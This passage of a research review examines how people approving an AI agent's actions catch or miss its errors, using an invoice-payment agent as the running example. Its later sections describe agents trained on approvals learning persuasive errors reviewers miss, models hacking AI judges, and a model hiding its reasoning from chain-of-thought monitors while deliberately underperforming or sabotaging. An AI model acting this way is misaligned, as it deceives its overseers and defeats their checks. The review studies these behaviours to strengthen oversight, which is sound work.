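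The physicians could also look up a diagnosis elsewhere, whereas the radiologists had little besides the image. This may help explain why the physicians resisted wrong advice better, although the two tasks differ in many other ways. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 article on medical education, reports that people defer more when a machine's output is harder to check independently. That is a reason for the invoice clerk to have supplier records that the agent cannot edit.

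### Failing to tell good advice from bad

Some reviewers often reject an AI system's advice but are no more likely to reject it when it is bad. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system programmed to be either fair or discriminatory. The professionals followed its advice in 55% of cases, regardless of which version they had.

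The Commission has described this result in two ways. EU Policy Lab (2024) concluded that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. The two descriptions are compatible. If each decision was between two applicants, people who ignored the advice completely would still have agreed with it about half the time. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of blind deference, but it suggests that the professionals failed to recognise discriminatory advice.

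In signal detection theory, a reviewer who refuses 45% of good proposals and 45% of bad ones has a d′ of zero. The professionals may have done somewhat better, because a discriminatory system can still recommend the right person in many cases. They also had their own biases, since the fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it.

HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people followed an AI's biased suggestions. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, and names and affiliations signalled each candidate's race. Four of the five had equal credentials, so the applications gave participants no reason to reject a biased suggestion. An overseer could have detected the bias only by comparing many decisions, which a person who approves actions one at a time seldom does.

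Reviewers cannot rely on their own sense of whether an AI has helped them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, had 185 medical students rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same, so students could not tell from feeling influenced whether the AI had helped them.

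### Supervising an agent on manipulative web pages

Approving an agent's actions differs from accepting a diagnosis, because what the agent read may have misled it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, a design that manipulates users into choices they would not otherwise make. Examples include a pre-ticked consent box and an extra item slipped into a shopping cart. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. They watched recordings of Operator, which they could pause. If they approved of its actions, they let the recording continue, and if they disagreed, they skipped the rest.

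On average, people avoided the dark patterns 85% of the time when they supervised Operator, up from 72% when they worked alone. The avoidance rate rose for ten of the 16 dark patterns, stayed the same for four and fell for two. But this compares a person alone with a person and an agent together, so Operator may account for much of the improvement. When Tang and colleagues earlier ran Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five cases most closely resemble per-action approval.

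| Dark pattern | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting already selected | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded consent | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information disguised | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

On average, supervisors avoided 54% of these five dark patterns, compared with 33% for people working alone. Supervision helped, but catching 54% would reduce risk by a factor of only about 2.2. Each condition had about 11 people per dark pattern, so the percentages for individual patterns are very uncertain.

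Supervisors often succeeded by being cautious. They ended the task when Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and so avoided manipulation they had not identified. Tang and colleagues did not measure the loss from abandoned tasks.

Supervising also narrowed people's attention to the agent's choices. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of those they did alone. One said the agent had clicked a product on a shopping page and "I did not even see other ones". Another accepted a purchase of rubbish bags, then looked at the page again and realised the bags might be too small. Thirteen of the 22 participants had to guess why Operator had made its choices, which left less attention for the page.

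A clerk could have the same trouble with a duplicate invoice. The payment matches an order, so the clerk can spot the problem only by seeing last week's payment to the same supplier. The prompt should therefore show related payments as well as the one the agent has chosen.

### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust a machine too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, some with randomly assigned access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians gained almost nothing from a tool that outperformed them. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or written poor prompts, but Goh and colleagues tested neither explanation.

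*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). It typically fell short of the better one on decision tasks and did better on tasks that involved creating content. It tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

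This suggests that approval may become less worthwhile for deployers as agents begin to outperform their reviewers, but not that approval makes a capable agent more dangerous. In most of these experiments people could replace a right answer with a wrong one, whereas a reviewer who can only accept or refuse cannot make a correct payment incorrect. For example, a reviewer might catch 60% of harmful proposals and refuse 6% of harmless ones. If 10 of the invoice agent's 10,000 monthly proposals are harmful, review reduces the number that take effect from 10 to 4. But the reviewer also stops about 600 harmless proposals, so the share of proposals handled correctly falls from 99.9% to 94%.

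A reviewer can still do harm in two ways. They can introduce an error while editing a proposal, such as a wrong account number, or refuse a protective step, such as freezing a suspicious payment. The deployer could send any edited payment to a second person and let the agent take reversible protective steps without approval.

### What experience, training and accountability change

Experience in the task had the largest measured effect. When the system's ratings were wrong, the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were correct about 26 percentage points more often than the least experienced. Experience with the machine may increase deference. Dratsch and colleagues used ten correct ratings to make their system credible, and a real agent may perform well for months before its first serious error. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people became much less complacent when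 a machine's reliability varied, but that practice alone did not reduce complacency.

Reviewers may keep deferring to the machine even after seeing it fail. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine reported an experiment in which people did not learn over several rounds to ignore an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how it worked. But they also mention child welfare experts in the United Kingdom who corrected an algorithm's mistakes.

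The evidence on training is less clear. The physicians in Pakistan followed wrong suggestions despite their 20 hours of training, but Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how many errors the training prevented, if any. In later flight-simulator experiments, Skitka and colleagues found that instruction about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Interface changes can help people who are already trained. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 trained physicians, accuracy information and a warning light for each case raised scores by 7.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

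Skitka and colleagues also found that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance. A company that holds a clerk accountable only for how quickly invoices get paid therefore gives the clerk little reason to look for contrary evidence.

Two-person crews did no better than individuals at noticing what the automation had missed. People also defer to other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Two clerks who check the same payment should therefore each decide before seeing the other's answer.

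### Loss of skill

If experience protects reviewers, a deployer has to consider how they will keep that experience. The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas. They took 1,443 examinations that the doctors did without the tool and compared those from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

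The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after it. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate, and it remained after adjustment for other factors.

Sánchez, who summarises the study, treats it as an early warning, not proof. AI use was not randomised, and three months is a short period. The patients may have differed between the two periods, for instance if doctors used the tool for those they thought most likely to have adenomas and examined the others without it. Detection could also have changed with the season or for some unrelated reason. Even if the tool caused the drop, the doctors may simply have become less watchful without it, and they could perhaps reverse that quickly.

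The drop has to be weighed against the benefit of such tools while they are in use. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, a similar tool raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital that always uses the tool could therefore detect more adenomas even if its doctors lose some skill. This reasoning does not apply to approval, because the reviewer's own judgement is supposed to catch the agent's errors. If a clerk's catch rate fell by a fifth, from 60% to 48%, review would reduce risk by a factor of 1.9 instead of 2.5, and the company might not notice.

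Sánchez proposes testing clinicians regularly without AI, though nobody has yet shown that this keeps patients safer. An accounts department could try something similar by having each clerk process a random sample of invoices every month without seeing the agent's proposals. The clerks would stay in practice, and the company could compare their payments with the agent's. At five minutes per invoice, a sample of fifty would take each clerk a little over four hours a month.

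## Adding deliberate friction to the review

A clerk who works out a payment before seeing the invoice agent's proposal can compare the two. A company can build this step into the approval process. Such a step is a cognitive forcing function, a feature of the interface or procedure that makes people think before they accept an answer. It deliberately slows the review, so the company needs to know which steps catch errors and where to put them.

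### From diagnosis to AI review

Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, described cognitive forcing strategies for doctors in 2003. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos explain in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that many wrong diagnoses come from doctors who have the necessary knowledge but put the facts together badly. Training can warn doctors about this in advance, whereas a forcing function acts while they are deciding. Examples include a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out" and a requirement to rule out an alternative diagnosis.

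The theory behind this is that people make most decisions with fast mental shortcuts and only occasionally reason slowly and with effort. The shortcuts usually work, and experts depend on them too. A forcing function is meant to interrupt these shortcuts when they are likely to fail.

The medical evidence was mixed from early on. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which forcing functions improved diagnosis more than training did. But *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a paper on eye doctors' views of AI support, cites a 2014 controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues that found that forcing strategies did not reduce diagnostic bias.

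An accounts department could use any of these forms:

| Friction | What the invoice clerk does | What it should interrupt | How a hurried clerk gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide first | Enters the account and amount from company records before the proposal appears | Anchoring, the pull of the first answer a person sees | Enters a guess, then switches to the agent's answer |
| Wait | Cannot approve for 30 seconds | The reflex click | Reads email for 30 seconds |
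| Answer on demand | Clicks to reveal the proposal | Passive reading of advice | Clicks every time |
| State a reason | Writes why the payment is right | Approval without grounds | Types "ok" |
| Name a possible error | Names something the agent may have wrongly assumed | Looking only for confirmation | Gives the same answer every time |
| Type the consequence | Types "4,200 dollars to a new account" | Not registering what the action does | Copies the words without reading them |
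| Second person | Waits for a colleague's separate judgement | One person's haste or blind spot | Leaves the checking to the colleague |

Asking reviewers to make their own decision before they see the AI's works only if they can do the task. A clerk can look up a supplier's account, but many users of a coding agent could not write the command they are approving. It is more practical to ask those users to name a possible error or type out what the command will do.

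### What friction changed in the 2021 experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested the first three forms on 199 online participants. Each participant saw photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the photos. In the rest, it failed to detect that ingredient and suggested removing another.

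The task had six versions. One had no AI. Two showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also gave the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. The other three added friction by making participants click to see the suggestion, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Each participant used two randomly chosen versions and answered 12 scored questions with each.

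| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion with friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the AI was wrong** | | | |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI on the ingredient to remove | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best swap overall | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI on the whole swap | – | 30% | 26% |
| **All questions** | | | |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 42% | 56% | 57% |
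| Made the best swap overall | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Friction reduced by a quarter the share of people who followed the AI to the wrong ingredient. The same reduction in a reviewer's errors would raise the risk reduction factor from about 1.6 to 2.1. For the whole swap, the difference between 30% and 26% could be due to chance. People without AI still did best on the questions the AI got wrong, so friction removed only part of the harm from bad advice.

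Friction did not improve overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, the share of people who chose the right ingredient when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. In an approval system, that drop would mean more false refusals. By the same rough calculation, friction raised sensitivity (d′) from about 0.2 to 0.5, so people got better at telling good advice from bad but remained poor at it. The three kinds of friction did not differ reliably, so these results give no reason to prefer having people answer first over simply making them wait.

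Participants rated the versions with friction as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). On average, they liked these versions slightly less, but that difference could be due to chance. The conflict between comfort and accuracy is clearer in the correlations. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, friction raised the share of best swaps from 2% to 11% among people above the median on this measure. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The groups differed much less on the first choice alone, where correct answers rose by 21 points in one and 17 in the other. The people who gained most also liked friction less than the immediate suggestion, while the others rated the two about equally.

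In a study of AI-assisted loan decisions, Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort between people high and low in this trait. That is too little evidence for a company to choose its reviewers by personality test.

### Friction applied to an agent's plan

A reviewer has more to judge in an agent's plan than in a single suggestion. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

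Before giving a final judgement, one group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and people who imagined a step failing accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically reliable, but neither group differed reliably from the control group. The experiment therefore suggests that looking for assumptions works better than imagining a failure, but it doesn't establish that either works better than adding no friction.

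A second analysis makes even this uncertain. After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, Ghosh and colleagues report accuracies of 33% for the assumptions group, 42% for both exercises, 52% for the control group and 58% for the group that imagined failure. This reverses the unadjusted order. They call the two analyses consistent, which makes sense only if the adjusted model predicted mistakes instead of correct answers. A deployer should not rely on the result until someone resolves the discrepancy.

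Participants rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either alone, but doing both did not reliably reduce their acceptance of faulty plans. A company that chose exercises based on what its clerks found helpful could easily pick ones that don't reliably reduce such approvals.

Interviews with another 12 people show how such questions might help. Some had read only the draft, and the questions prompted them to return to the plan and the source documents. One noticed that the AI had assumed it had information that the documents did not contain. A clerk who has to ask "where did the agent get this account number?" might notice a similar problem, provided the prompt links to the source. Other interviewees found the exercise redundant when they already understood the plan, and one called the assumptions question "more annoying than helpful".

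### When thinking harder does not help

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with biased AI recommendations. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people low in need for cognition. One possible reason is that a reviewer who shares the AI's bias will reach the same conclusion after more thought. Similarly, an extra pause would not help a clerk who checks a payment against supplier records that contain the fraudster's account number.

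Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a compulsory written reply in their own experiment. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to influence them at ten set points. For example, it warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. A separate AI monitored the conversation and warned some participants when it detected manipulation.

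Participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations when they saw no warning and 53.7% when they saw one they could dismiss. When they had to write a reply before continuing, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ reliably from either of the other figures. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that the required reply would work best.

The experiment suggests that information given at the right moment can matter more than the effort a prompt requires, though with about 30 people in each group, it was too small to show that writing a reply made the warning less effective. The warning named the suspected kind of manipulation, whereas a timer or an empty text box gives the reviewer no new facts. Telling the invoice clerk that "this account number first appeared in today's email" may therefore help more than asking the clerk to justify the payment.

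### Explanations that make checking cheaper

In many experiments, explanations have not helped people spot an AI's mistakes, as developers often hope they will. People have sometimes taken the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that whether explanations help depends on how much work they save. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people may reasonably skip the check. For example, adding up an AI's calorie estimates for each ingredient of a meal is about as hard as estimating the total oneself.

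In five studies, 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, where solving the problem alone took much more work, explanations reduced this overreliance, and explanations that were easier to follow reduced it further. Larger payments for correct answers also made people less likely to accept wrong ones. In the last study, participants placed a higher value on explanations that were easier to understand or that came with harder mazes.

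A simple inequality expresses the same idea. A reviewer who weighs costs and benefits will check a proposal when

q × s × B > K

Here q is the chance that the proposal is wrong, s is the chance that a check would reveal the error, B is what the reviewer gains by catching it, and K is the time and effort a check takes. If a check takes two minutes and always reveals an error, but only one payment in 1,000 is wrong, the clerk finds about one error for every 33 hours of checking.

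Good explanations lower K. A reviewer can check a changed account number in seconds if the old and new numbers appear side by side with the differing digits highlighted. The agent's written argument that the payment is legitimate may take as long to verify as the invoice would take to process by hand.

Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret forcing functions in the same terms, as changing how much time or effort each choice takes. If the clerk has to wait 30 seconds anyway, a 30-second check takes no extra time. The clerk can still do something else during the wait, so the wait works best when the evidence is already on the screen.

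A maze is unusually easy to check because the participant can see everything needed. The clerk may need a fact from outside the prompt, such as whether a supplier really changed banks. The agent's explanations cannot make that check reliable, but the company can make it easier by putting a trusted telephone number beside the request.

Research on partial explanations supports the same conclusion. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would engage more with an explanation if they were given only part of it. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network; in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues' summary, partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more. Designers should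 therefore not hide useful facts from reviewers just to make the review harder.

### Where to spend thirty seconds

Suppose the company adds a 30-second wait, with the evidence on screen, to every one of the invoice agent's 10,000 monthly actions. Alternatively, it adds the wait only to the riskiest 2%, or 200 actions. Ten of the 10,000 proposals are harmful, and the clerk catches 60% of them without the wait. Assume that:

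- the wait reduces misses by a quarter, as friction did for the choice of ingredient in the 2021 experiment;
- it adds one percentage point to false refusals, each of which takes five minutes to correct;
- the clerk's time costs 40 dollars an hour;
- the riskiest 200 actions include six of the ten harmful ones.

| Each month | Wait on all 10,000 | Wait on the riskiest 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | 83 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes |
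| Extra false refusals | 100 | 2 |
| Total extra cost | 3,670 dollars | 73 dollars |
| Extra harmful actions stopped | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Cost per extra harmful action stopped | 3,670 dollars | 120 dollars |

The targeted wait gives 60% of the benefit of a wait on every action, for 2% of the cost. Extending it to the other 9,800 actions would stop another 0.4 harmful actions a month, at about 9,000 dollars per harmful action stopped. That is worthwhile only if the harms the ranking misses are very expensive.

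Targeting is worthwhile even when the ranking is poor. If the 200 actions ranked riskiest included only one harmful action, the cost would be about 730 dollars for each additional harmful action stopped. The advantage disappears only when the ranking does no better than chance. The ranking should consider how much damage an action could do as well as how likely it is to be harmful.

The assumption that misses fall by a quarter comes from a short task about food, and it probably overstates the benefit of the untargeted wait. The untargeted wait would interrupt the clerk 500 times a day and take more than four hours in total, while the targeted wait would interrupt the clerk ten times a day and take five minutes in total.

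With so few interruptions, the company can use a better check than a timer. Spending two minutes on each of the 200 actions would take less than seven hours a month. In those two minutes, the clerk could look up the supplier's account independently and enter it before seeing the agent's version, and the software could then compare the two. For the few largest payments to new accounts, the company could also require a call to the supplier and a second person's approval.

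Buçinca and colleagues likewise suggest reserving the strongest friction for the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, chosen partly by the AI's own uncertainty. Selecting by uncertainty would miss confident mistakes and successful fraud, so an approval system also needs fixed triggers, such as a changed account number.

### How friction wears off

People get used to friction as they do to any repeated prompt. After a month of typing phrases like "4,200 dollars to a new account", a clerk may type them without considering whether the account is right. *Who Does What*, a study of the roles people give language models in decisions, notes that some research has found forcing functions may worsen automation bias, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians.

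Studies of computer security warnings suggest some remedies. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which varying a warning's appearance slowed habituation, and a brain-imaging study in which people ignored warnings much less when the warnings did not interrupt another task. They also cite work in which designs that temporarily blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. An approval system could therefore hold risky payments until the clerk finishes the current invoice.

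The review works better if it asks a question whose answer depends on the evidence. The clerk can answer yes to "Have you checked the account?" every time, and changing the colours will not help for long. To answer "What are the last four digits in the supplier record?", the clerk has to open the record. The software can compare the answer with the record and refuse the payment if they differ.

Some reviewers will avoid friction altogether if they can. Louise David and colleagues at Radboud University analyzed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. Buçinca and colleagues expect users to resist systems that demand mental effort. Programmers who already turn off ordinary permission prompts would probably turn off more demanding ones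 sooner.

A company can stop its clerks from changing the setting, but they can still approve payments without thinking. If the friction falls on too many harmless payments, clerks will look for shortcuts, such as pasting in a stock reason or splitting a payment to stay below the limit. They have less reason to do so if the friction is rare and sometimes reveals a real problem. The company should let clerks report triggers that never find anything, and have someone else decide whether to remove those triggers.

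A deployer cannot tell from existing experiments how quickly these effects appear. Participants took about 15 minutes in Buçinca and colleagues' study, and sessions lasted about an hour in Ghosh and colleagues' study. The participants had no backlog of work or colleagues waiting for an answer. Ghosh and colleagues call for tests in real workplaces, where time pressure could weaken or strengthen the effects.

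A company could run such a test on its own risky payments for six months, randomly assigning half to an evidence question and the rest to the ordinary prompt, with the same clerks reviewing both. It would compare review times and false refusals each month, and plant errors to measure whether the evidence question helps clerks catch more of them. If the question helps in the first month but not in the sixth, the clerks have probably learned to answer it without thinking about the payment.

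## Judging whether the AI could mislead its reviewer

Planting errors measures how well a clerk catches the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. A clerk who catches 90% of swapped digits and duplicate invoices may do much worse with an approval-seeking agent, one that tends to propose whatever people accept, because that agent makes different errors. An agent can learn to do this without any intention to deceive if its training counts acceptance as success.

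### How training selects the errors people miss

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model to earn higher predicted ratings. The developer wants correct answers, but the ratings record only what looked correct to the raters.

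Raters usually approve of answers that are in fact correct, so training improves the model. They mark down obvious errors, which teaches the model to avoid them, but they reward convincing errors as if they were correct. The errors that remain after training are therefore mostly the ones people miss. If looking right is easier to learn than being right, training may even make these errors more common.

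Suppose the invoice clerk catches 90% of ordinary errors but only 30% of persuasive ones. The agent makes ten harmful proposals a month, nine ordinary and one persuasive, and its developer then trains it on the clerk's approvals. The table shows two possible results. In the first, each kind of error becomes rarer in proportion to how often the clerk catches it. In the second, the agent still makes ten errors a month but learns to make them all persuasive.

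| | Ordinary errors | Persuasive errors | Average catch rate | Harmful actions that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9 | 1 | 84% | 1.6 |
| Refused errors become rarer | 0.9 | 0.7 | 64% | 0.6 |
| All errors become persuasive | 0 | 10 | 30% | 7.0 |

If refused errors become rarer, the company is better off, but an owner who still assumed an 84% catch rate would expect only half the harm that occurs. If all errors become persuasive, harm more than quadruples and review reduces the risk by a factor of only 1.4. A test with ordinary errors would show a 90% catch rate in every row.

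An agent trained on other people's ratings may still mislead the clerk by exploiting weaknesses that most people share, such as trusting a fluent account of the work. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop when developers also train on approvals from daily use. They did not measure this effect, but they hypothesise that tired reviewers accept confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, training produces more of these, and reviewers then scrutinise even less. They argue that developers should check approvals against independent measures before relying on them. For example, the invoice agent's developer could train it on payments that a later audit confirmed rather than on the clerk's approvals.

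### The 2024 experiment and its critics

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real people. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Reviewers judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

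People approved more of the trained models' answers, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that reviewers caught fell in all three settings:

| Task and source of the reward | Caught before training | Caught after training | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 59.0% | 34.9% | 2.4 before, 1.5 after |
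| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | 53.3% | 29.8% | 2.1 before, 1.4 after |
| Programming, two simple tests | 70.4% | 52.1% | 3.4 before, 2.1 after |

The reviewers worked as hard after the model's training as before it. They used the full three minutes for the reading questions both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

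In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the training setup may explain much of this result. The software cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the reading examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the model that supplied the reward never saw the passage. The trained model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

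Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the setting based on chatbot users' preferences. With the full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and no longer fell as reward rose. The same was true of the newer model with the shortened passages, so the original result may also depend on the older model. They did not repeat the study with human reviewers or retrain models in the other two settings. The 2024 figures are therefore weak evidence of how much ordinary RLHF lowers a catch rate.

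Chandna and colleagues do accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products that learned from their users' feedback, which they distinguish from paid annotators' ratings. A clerk's approvals are user feedback, so the researchers' criticism should not reassure a company that plans to train its agent on those approvals.

The effect is easier to reproduce when a language model does the judging. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), an AI judge ended up accepting more than 99% of the complete but wrong answers from models trained against it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a model trained on maths problems quickly learned to exploit a weaker AI judge. That judge could not change during training. A clerk can become more suspicious after discovering a costly mistake, but may never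 discover a mistake that was presented persuasively.

### Approval as a form of safety

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was more hopeful about approval. Worried that goal-directed machines may pursue objectives of their own, he proposed a different kind of agent in *Approval directed agents*. It would consider how highly an overseer would rate each possible action if they thought about it at length, then take the action with the highest expected rating. An informed overseer would give a very low rating to any plan to mislead them, so the agent would not choose one. A later reassessment, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, also argues that these agents would not lie to their supervisors, because the supervisors would not want them to.

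One objection is that real overseers are not so well informed. An agent that learns from a clerk's eight-second decisions will predict what the clerk accepts in eight seconds. Defenders of the proposal reply that predicting approval is safer than training an agent to maximise it, because a mistaken prediction is not an attempt to exploit the clerk. This difference is real, but an agent that picks the payment with the highest predicted approval from many options will still tend to pick one whose approval it has overestimated.

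Another objection is that the overseer's understanding limits what the agent can usefully do. If an agent justifies a design with physics that nobody else can follow, the overseer has to approve it on trust or give up its benefits. Christiano proposed improving the overseer along with the agent, using AI assistance to keep the overseer always slightly ahead. The reassessment is for people who doubt that his method for doing this, Iterated Distillation and Amplification, would work.

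Even if Christiano is right, his proposal does not give a deployer a substitute for alignment. The agent would be safe because of how it chooses its actions, whether or not a reviewer approved them. The developer would still have to show that the agent chooses its actions this way, and per-action approval was supposed to reduce the need for that kind of evidence.

### How persuasive and how visible current systems are

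An agent must be persuasive enough to talk a reviewer into a bad decision. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in 18,978 conversations. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000.

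In policy conversations, AI systems changed people's views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). The gap was somewhat smaller with people who knew more about the issue. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to a charity.

These systems were told to persuade, so the experiments do not measure how often an agent would try to mislead a clerk. A clerk can also look up the right answer in the supplier record, while a policy opinion has no such record to check against. Still, an owner should not assume that a sensible clerk will see through a bad argument.

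Much of the AI's advantage came from the amount of information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and answered almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited its replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A company could therefore limit its agent's explanations to a sentence or two and prevent it from arguing with a clerk who refuses. Nobody appears to have tested this precaution on permission prompts.

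Reviewers and automated monitors can also read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. This helps only if the reasoning reveals what the agent is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that the chain of thought reveals this less dependably in its new model, GPT-6 Astra, than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests it avoided detection while deliberately underperforming or carrying out sabotage tasks.

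OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and it considers Astra better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Monitoring produced those flags, so Astra may have received fewer partly because it is harder to monitor, though OpenAI also reports better results in its other alignment evaluations.

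A better-aligned agent can do as much harm as the one it replaces if its harmful proposals are harder for reviewers to spot. If an agent makes half as many harmful proposals but the catch rate falls from 90% to 80%, the same number get through. OpenAI did not measure how well people review Astra's actions, so a company that switches to a new model needs to measure the catch rate again.

### When the reviewer could not have done the work

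A clerk can compare two account numbers, but a manager who asks an agent to reorganise a database may have no such simple check. The manager can tell whether they asked for the change, but not whether it will preserve every record. Their approval then depends mainly on what the agent tells them about its work.

Developers hope to close this gap by giving the reviewer AI help. In a critique, a second model looks for faults in the proposal. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and the reviewer decides between them. Developers hope that refuting a false claim is easier than defending one convincingly, which would let the reviewer recognise a better answer without being able to produce it.

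Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested critics with AI judges. A stronger model solved programming or logic problems, and a weaker one judged whether each solution was correct. In three of five pairs of models, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights recognising correct and incorrect solutions equally. The critic made no reliable difference in the other two pairs.

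The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they had so few pairs. They also found that a single critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate. For the database, the critic might name a table that the change would delete, and the manager could then look for that table in a test copy. If the critic only outputs "safe" or "unsafe", the manager has no specific claim to check and can only defer to another AI.

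Debate has helped people too, though not enough to make them dependable reviewers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development. The participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of an AI model, but did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements.

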